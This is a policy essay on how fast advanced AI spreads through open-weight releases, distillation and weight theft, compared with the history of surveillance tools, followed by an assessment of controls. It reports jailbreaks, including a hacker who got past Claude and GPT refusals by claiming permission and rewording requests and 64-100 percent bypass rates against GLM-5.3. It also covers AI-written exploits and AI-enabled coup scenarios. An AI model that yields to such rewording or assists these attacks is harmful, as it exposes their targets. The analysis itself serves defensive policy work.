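National governments are spending heavily on AI. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that armed forces adopt AI faster than companies or hospitals because they fear falling behind rivals, can keep failures secret, and leave taxpayers and civilians to bear the consequences of mistakes. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. These contracts did little to bring AI to smaller users, since all four companies were already selling it to the public. The closest match to the old federal grants is in Los Angeles, where police used a state grant to pay for Peregrine's fusion platform. The evidence that government funding spreads AI to smaller users is weak.

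The evidence for cheap subscriptions is much stronger. AI companies sell access through a chat page or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. A two-person firm can therefore use a model that it could not afford to build. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost of the best ones.

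Subscribers depend on a supplier that can watch for misuse and close their accounts. According to Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. In this case, a national government got its capability from a product sold to the public.

Makers also adapt their products for smaller customers. AI companies sell small, cheap versions of their models, and surveillance suppliers build AI into products for new markets. Flock Safety's sales page *Flock FreeForm* offers plain-language search of camera footage to police, shops and corporate security teams. The evidence is good for surveillance suppliers but weaker for AI companies, which did not start by selling to national agencies and so did not have to move downmarket.

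Rebuilding is the best documented channel after subscriptions. Meta, Amazon and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have all published weights. A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot tell how much of those companies' progress came from distillation and how much from their own research, so the evidence is strong that rebuilding happens but weaker on how companies do it.

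Stolen weights have mattered least so far. The best-known cases are leaks by people who had legitimate access, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. Neither was the strongest model of its day. Most thieves also have little reason to take the risk if they can wait a few months and download something similar for free, but a rival government that wants the model sooner has more reason to try.

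### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index that combines many test results into one score. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a closed model on public sale reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

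Other researchers used different tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a general index from the research group Epoch AI, while Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. Two government bodies tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. One was CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. The other was Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

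| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall score, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Overall capability since January 2026 | The best at each date | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Several | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
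| Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated attack on a whole network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

Some of these figures are probably too low. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with models they had not released. Developers can also tune their models to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and estimates a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

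The lag has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in November 2026. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* forecast that open-weight models would catch up on that date, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days for the same day. Hacking ability may be an exception. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, and its latest figures are shorter, although Epoch AI's October figure is near the top of AISI's new range.

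Even a ten-month lag would be shorter than the lag for any of the six surveillance tools, the shortest of which was about a year, for data fusion. But the AI figures measure the time until anybody could download a model of the same quality, while the plate-reader figure measures the time until a certain share of police agencies had bought the readers. Small towns could have bought plate readers years before they did. Most small users also lack the hardware for the largest open-weight models and have to rent servers. Models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best models within about a year, according to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

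Running costs are not much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro does not get as far.

### Falling costs and the leaders' head start

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread while the biggest companies stay ahead. They describe the performance of a model by the formula

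p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, f_h converts that money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a, so the same performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same money also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit too, so they reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

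The paper cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in recognizing images halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and that chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching that accuracy to about a thirteenth in two years. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At the same rates, matching it would cost about $8 million after two years, $620,000 after four and $49,000 after six. Language models may improve at a different rate from image software, but the one example in the paper is close to this rate. Two years after OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on training GPT-3, the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

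Leaders can widen their advantage by spending more each year, as OpenAI did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They can also lose it if performance reaches a level where further improvement hardly matters. Pilz and colleagues give face recognition as an example, which fits the history of Clearview, a company that succeeded without a technical lead.

The basic model assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves, though the paper discusses exceptions. The most important is open-weight releases, which let people use a model without paying for its training. Falling costs alone would take years to make a $100 million model affordable for a small company, whereas published weights do it in months. The short lag therefore depends on a few rich companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. If Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped, the lag for everybody else could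 grow from months to years.

### Where the comparison with surveillance tools fails

Anyone could use ChatGPT from November 2022, more than two years before the Pentagon signed its four contracts. Outsiders could tell from a national agency's early use of plate readers or cell-site simulators what might reach local police next. They have no such warning with general-purpose AI, because companies, criminals and police get a new model at about the same time, unless its developer holds it back or releases it only to selected customers.

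A surveillance tool usually does one job, so a government can name it in a law or an export license. A single AI model can write a school newsletter, summarize a witness statement and look for flaws in a hospital's software. A rule aimed at finding software flaws would also affect the other uses, and the hospital may want the model to find those flaws before an attacker does.

Copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a town that wants to watch 30 more streets has to rent 30 more cameras. A model's owner can make as many copies as there are computers to run them, and nobody can recall the copies. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI points out that people with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, its testers asked again a few times. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused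 none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

However, an AI model does not contain a town's plate scans or billions of labeled faces. Anyone who wants to follow a car still needs cameras or access to somebody else's. For plate readers and face searches, AI therefore mostly helps people with access to the data do more with it.

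### AI inside police tools

Fusion platforms and plate readers collect more records than police have time to examine. Palantir sent as many as 120 engineers to JPMorgan, and an analyst who had come from the CIA produced the New Orleans list of likely shooters. Small police departments have no such specialists, which is one reason they adopted these tools slowly. AI reduces this shortage of skilled staff.

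In August 2025 Flock announced software that lets officers describe what they want in ordinary language and returns a few dozen relevant images within seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). On Flock Safety's sales page, an officer says that finding the right car used to mean looking through as many as 6,000 camera records, and that one click can now return three results. The page is an advertisement and gives no figure for how often the right car is missing from those three.

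Plain-language search also lets officers use license plate readers to look for people, which the cameras' buyers may not have expected. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports at least hundreds of such searches, including ones for a "person on skateboard" and a heavy man in a black and white hat. Some mentioned the person's race or signs of their political views.

A newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, can find people by their movements without a license plate, a name or a reported crime, according to *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a WIRED investigation. Years earlier, the Border Patrol used an algorithm for a similar purpose, supported by its own intelligence unit. A town police department can now get a comparable tool from a supplier. The ACLU objects that such software could treat people as suspicious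 just for living in certain neighborhoods.

Fusion platforms are changing in the same way. Since 2023 Palantir has sold a version of its software that lets users question their data through a language model. An officer who can ask which cars passed both burglary scenes no longer needs to know how the databases fit together. Connecting those databases is still slow, and the records still contain errors. A fluent answer may also make officers less likely to open the original report and notice that the software has merged the records of two men with the same name.

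### Anonymous writers and software flaws

AI can also replace an investigator in the patient work of identifying the person behind an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, tested this in stages. A language model read what each account had written and noted clues such as a job, a city or a hobby. Software then searched a set of named profiles for similar people, and a model compared the best candidates and decided whether any matched.

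In a test that linked users of the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, the method found up to 68 percent of the people while 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of accuracy. The test used people who had linked their own accounts, with the links removed, so that the right answers were known. People who take care to hide would be harder to find. But the method needs only public text and a language model, so a private individual could use it without access to a police database. It would also have been useful to the police in Calexico, California, who looked for damaging material on residents who had filed complaints.

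The clearest recent result on software flaws concerns the Firefox browser, whose code is public. Anyone can see a repair to a security flaw before users receive the update, so an attacker can work out what was wrong and attack people who have not yet updated. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such repairs and got working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. One exploit let a website copy files from any visitor's computer.

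That is far less than NSO charged per phone, but the prices are not comparable, because Pegasus relied on zero-day exploits and the Firefox exploits work only until the browser updates. An attacker also has to get people to visit the website. The result is most worrying for people who update late.

Models are less reliable at running a complete attack. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then got stuck. The network had no staff or software defending it, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack, but most schools and small firms are not well defended.

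### Rapid spread, slow adoption or concentration

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the agencies believe that governments can no longer keep hostile actors from getting these capabilities. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding software flaws. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it wrote that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe." The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

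Events have since partly tested those warnings. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos, and in early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he wrote that little seemed to have changed. Later that month, a rush of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October." In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and he now expects an expensive and difficult period for software companies. Finding a flaw also helps the software's maker fix it, so a rise in reported flaws does not necessarily mean more harm.

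In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria (2026) wrote that, as of September, he had seen no increase in the use of previously unknown flaws. Criminals were doing well enough with flaws that were years old. But he expects them to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack for them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are the best-known advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting those products widely adopted, and describes a big gap between a capable model and a useful product. Organizations have to change how they work before they benefit, and that change takes years. The slow spread of plate readers to the smallest American sheriffs' offices supports this view.

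Kapoor and Narayanan make a different argument about crime. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change, but argue that defenders can adapt. Automated programs have been better than humans at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them, yet they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. Someone planning a biological attack still has to get materials and equipment and learn to use them, so society can put checks on those steps. Kapoor and Narayanan expect trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids during the transition and want governments to spend much more on protecting them.

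Derek Thompson, the journalist they were replying to, thinks AI is less predictable than earlier technologies because models can develop dangerous abilities that their makers did not foresee. The record of stolen exploits also weakens the argument that defences adapt. WannaCry and the thieves who used Coruna exploited flaws that Microsoft and Apple had already fixed, and succeeded because many people had not installed the updates. If an attacker can turn a published fix into an exploit for $1,000, users have less time to install the fix.

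Other researchers worry more about too few people having advanced AI than about too many. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that replaced those people could let a small group inside a government or an AI company take control. Poland's misuse of Pegasus is a mild example of the same mechanism. The spyware needed few operators, and the judges who might have refused saw only what officials chose to show them. Secrecy makes such misuse harder to correct, as Sullivan argues about military AI.

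Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this fear, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* that policies designed to stop AI from spreading concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to have it. People who fear criminals more reply that once an open-weight model is released, criminals will always have access to it.

AI capabilities can spread and concentrate at the same time, as Pilz and colleagues' two effects imply. Anyone can soon download a model as good as the best from a few months earlier, while a few companies have something better and far more chips to run it on. A person with one copy of a model cannot do what a company or state can do with a million. The main disagreement is therefore about how much a lead of a few months matters. In plate reading it would have mattered very little. In hacking it could matter a great deal, because whoever has the better model can find flaws first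 and either fix them or exploit them.

### Predictions that can be checked

The record supports the following forecasts.

1. In December 2027 the best open-weight model will be between two and eight months behind the best closed model on public sale, on the index that Raschka used. A lag of more than a year would suggest that Chinese companies had stopped publishing their best models or could no longer afford to train them.
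2. By the end of September 2027 a downloadable model will match the December 2026 score of the best public closed model on Epoch AI's hacking index. That allows nine months, compared with a recent lag of six to seven.
3. By the end of 2027 a security company will document an attack that infected more than 10,000 devices using an exploit that AI wrote from a published repair. If criminals are still relying on old exploits by then, Sanabria's explanation will look stronger, and so will the case that defenders can adapt.
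4. By the end of 2027, published search logs will show at least 10,000 police searches for people by their appearance, compared with the hundreds that 404 Media found. This can be tested only if states keep letting the public see the logs.
5. Through the end of 2028, fewer than five American town or county police forces will be on public record as having bought remote spyware. AI may make exploits cheaper, but police will still need a wiretap order to intercept calls and messages live, and will still find it easier to unlock a phone they have seized.
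6. None of the ten highest-scoring downloadable models at the end of 2027 will be a stolen copy of a closed one. A theft of that importance would show that companies' security now matters more than their decisions about what to publish.
7. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will still be the three leading developers on Epoch AI's general index in December 2027. Their models held the top places in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If an open-weight model takes first place, the fear of concentration will lose much of its force, at least as far as the models themselves are concerned.

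## Which past controls could work for advanced AI

Companies and governments are already trying five controls on advanced AI that resemble earlier controls on surveillance tools. They sell some models only to vetted customers, test models before release, restrict chip exports, guard model weights against theft, and hold police and companies responsible for how they use AI. Most of the 2026 evidence is about models that are good at hacking, because those are the models companies have held back.

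### Selling only to vetted customers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected defenders of important software, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak. Both companies require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The models run on the companies' own servers, so the companies can monitor what customers do and end their access.

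Checking who customers are matters because an attack and an authorized security test can look the same. Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using two ordinary closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' defenses. They flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

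The Clearview settlement, which barred most private customers from the company's face search, is the closest precedent for advanced AI. It remained effective because a competitor would need billions of photos to offer the same service. Controls on cell-site simulator sales were weaker because police went to another manufacturer when Harris stopped selling. Vetting therefore works while the seller can cut off access and nobody else offers an equivalent. Anthropic met both conditions in April, but an open-weight rival appeared in August.

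That rival was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, during which only selected security partners had access. After that, anyone could download the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison, but Epoch AI's researchers also encountered no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

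### How much time a restriction buys

About 143 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Lee and Barry estimate the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, which would fit with GLM-5.3 being slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. Restricting a model therefore gives defenders at most five to seven months, and less if another company sells a similar model more freely. In June, OpenAI made its own hacking model more permissive, and that model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

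Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Suppose defenders find a flaw f months after the restricted release, and the software's maker takes another w months to ship a fix. If an open-weight model catches up after L months, users have L - f - w months to install it. If half of the remaining unpatched devices update every h months, the share still exposed when the open-weight model arrives is

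share = 2^(-(L - f - w)/h)

The table assumes that finding the flaw takes two months and fixing it takes one. The update speeds are invented to show how much they matter.

| How fast users update | Still exposed if an open model catches up in 5 months | Still exposed if it takes 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remainder every month | 25% | 9% |
| Half of the remainder every three months | 63% | 45% |
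| Never | 100% | 100% |

Firefox is close to the best case for patching, because one organization maintains the code and now ships updates every week. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Phones can stay unpatched for more than three times as long as a seven-month head start. In January 2024, Apple fixed the newest browser flaw that the Coruna kit used, but thieves were still infecting iPhones with the kit at the end of 2025. Security cameras, door controls and heating systems may be worse, because organizations often lose track of them and seldom update them, according to a specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*.

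Publishing a fix can also help attackers find and exploit the flaw within days. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry report that GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took 12 hours. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed.

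Hiding the source code provides only limited protection. Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks that took full control of Windows after Anthropic gave it 21 fixes for the system's core, whose source code is not public.

A head start can therefore hurt people who update late, since each fix shows attackers where to look. To protect these users, Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Ament, Edelman and Barry also advise software makers to keep the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster.

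### The arguments over restricting release

The strongest argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time while fewer attackers have the best tools. Project Glasswing's users found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before a comparable open-weight model existed. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." But the Glasswing total counts flaws found, not flaws fixed on people's devices.

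Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restricting models hurts defenders more than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into any organization they want. They are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams would catch them, so restricting those models mostly deprives defenders. Saxe recommends releasing closed models widely, monitoring their use, and responding quickly to abuse.

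Some attackers do use closed models, including Uren's hacker and the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic reported in 2025. Monitoring caught neither before the damage began. Saxe is also right that a restricted program can leave out small defenders. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai made the same complaint when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools. A company could address this by vetting many more defenders, which costs money but does not require opening the model to everyone.

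Uren objects that open alternatives make restriction "an unwinnable battle," so governments should spend their effort on better security. But the two can work together, because the months gained by restriction are useful only if people spend them fixing software. Before October's rush of serious flaws, Lambert argued that the world would have been "fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos in April, but nobody can test what would have happened without the restriction.

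The evidence supports briefly restricting access to a model that is much better at hacking than anything already available, provided that many defenders get access and the company says when the restriction will end. It gives little support to restrictions that continue after an equivalent model is free to download. Even short restrictions raise a problem of power, because someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

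### Government access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models returned on July 1.

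OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By July 8 the administration had approved a general release, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Twelve days is far too short for defenders to do much patching. Officials can still learn from an early test what a model can do, which helps them warn hospitals and power companies.

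Both episodes show that the government can withdraw a closed American model very quickly. It never had that power over license-plate readers, which towns could keep running. But the government does not have this power over the models that are hardest to control. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and leaves "state-of-the-art" undefined. Z.ai has little reason to cooperate with the framework. "China doesn't care about that," a source says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

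The White House has not published the framework, and some companies may not volunteer for reviews because they do not know enough about them, according to Semafor. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is even unclear whether companies in the program may share their models with other governments, which matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because it tests American models. The FBI's agreements on cell-site simulators imposed similar secrecy, which kept judges from learning how police had found a suspect.

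Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which describes how an administration could abuse the arrangement. The administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election, or delay one company's release while letting its rival's go ahead. These examples are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

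Two critics disagree about the order's value, but both want more law. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers it a useful framework that should have been mandatory. Germany's ruling on data fusion offers a model because it let police keep the software but required state parliaments to set the conditions for its use.

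Early access carries another risk. A government that uses a new model to find software flaws will be tempted to keep some of them for spying, and it could lose control of them, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Early access protects the public only if officials report the flaws to the companies that can fix them.

### Export controls on chips

The chips that train and run the largest models are physical goods, and very few companies can make the best ones. The US government requires licenses to export many of these chips to China. With fewer chips, Chinese developers have less computing power to train new models and can run fewer copies of the ones they have.

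Export controls on spyware did little to shrink that market because engineers could start another firm in another country. Controls on chips are more likely to work because a chip factory is much harder to move or replace. Enforcement also matters because a license rule that nobody polices mainly burdens honest sellers. Germany's case against FinFisher over unlicensed exports, for example, ended with the company closing.

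Smuggling shows that enforcement is imperfect. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted chips made by Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. Court cases don't reveal the total number of chips reaching China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024. Such a wide range makes any precise claim about how well the controls work doubtful.

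Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Mantell and Stewart. American companies also spend more, so the controls explain only part of the difference. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing models a few months behind the best. The lag might be shorter without the controls, but nobody can measure that directly.

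Chip controls probably limit how widely developers can use their models more than how capable those models are. A company with a tenth of a rival's chips may have an equally good model but be unable to serve as many customers or run as many copies to search for flaws. The controls also work slowly, because developers keep the chips they already have.

### Protecting model weights

Vetting and early review both fail if somebody steals the weights. A theft in the first week would wipe out the defenders' head start, and the company could not shut down the thief's copy.

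Peter Williams was able to steal files from Trenchant's isolated network because the company lacked two protections. No employee should be able to copy the most valuable files alone, and the people who investigate a theft should not report to anyone who had access to the stolen files.

Model weights are larger than exploits, which makes them a little harder to steal. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 640 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them out through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take more than seven days, long enough to detect the theft. But 640 gigabytes fits easily on a portable drive, so companies also have to control who can connect a device to the machines that hold the weights.

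The public has little evidence of how well AI companies do this. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent failures in the companies' tests on faulty testing environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. He suggests that Congress require the companies to report incidents. Such a rule would at least show whether thefts and near misses are common. Without it, a company has a strong reason to keep quiet, as JPMorgan did about its insider.

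### Rules on use, logging and liability

Rules on users apply no matter who made the model. A state can require police to get a warrant before searching camera footage for people by their appearance, whether the software came from Flock or a developer in Beijing. It can also limit how long police keep data. New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping license plate records would leave an AI model almost nothing to analyze.

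Logs helped expose many officers who misused plate readers, and those logs were usually on the supplier's system. A police department that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may have no such record. The law would have to require the department to store each question, the answer, the officer's name and the reason for asking, and to let an outside auditor read them. Few departments looked for misuse of plate readers, so requiring only logs would probably achieve little.

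Liability gives companies a reason to be careful. The Illinois lawsuit against Clearview produced nationwide limits on its business in two years, while the Federal Trade Commission did not act against Rite Aid until three years after the company had stopped using facial recognition. People can sue only if they learn what happened to them, so a right to sue works best alongside a duty to notify them.

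These rules work on users who have a license, a budget or a reputation to lose, as most police departments and companies do. They don't work on a thief hiding abroad, who has none of these to lose, although hacking is still a crime whatever tool the thief uses.

### What still works after a download

AISI points out that monitoring, banning users and withdrawing a model all require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. Some of the five controls still have an effect after publication.

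| Control | Effect on a model that anyone can download |
|---|---|
| Vetting customers | None by the developer; companies that rent out computers could still vet users |
| Government access before release | Helps officials prepare, but cannot recall the model |
| Chip export controls | Limit how many copies some users can run, and slow the training of later models |
| Protecting weights | None for that model; still protects unpublished ones |
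| Rules on use, logging and liability | Still bind police and companies; deter criminals weakly |

The companies that rent out computers are the most neglected of these. Small users of the largest open-weight models mostly send their requests to a hosting company, which could check who they are and watch for attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry triggered no safeguards at any provider when they attacked Firefox. Requiring such checks would make hacking harder for the many people who rent, though some customers would move to hosts in other countries, and the checks would not stop a well-funded group with its own machines.

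American law may limit how far government can restrict the weights themselves. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave federal officials little room to regulate them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Rules for hosting companies might raise fewer of these problems, since they would regulate a service instead of a publication.
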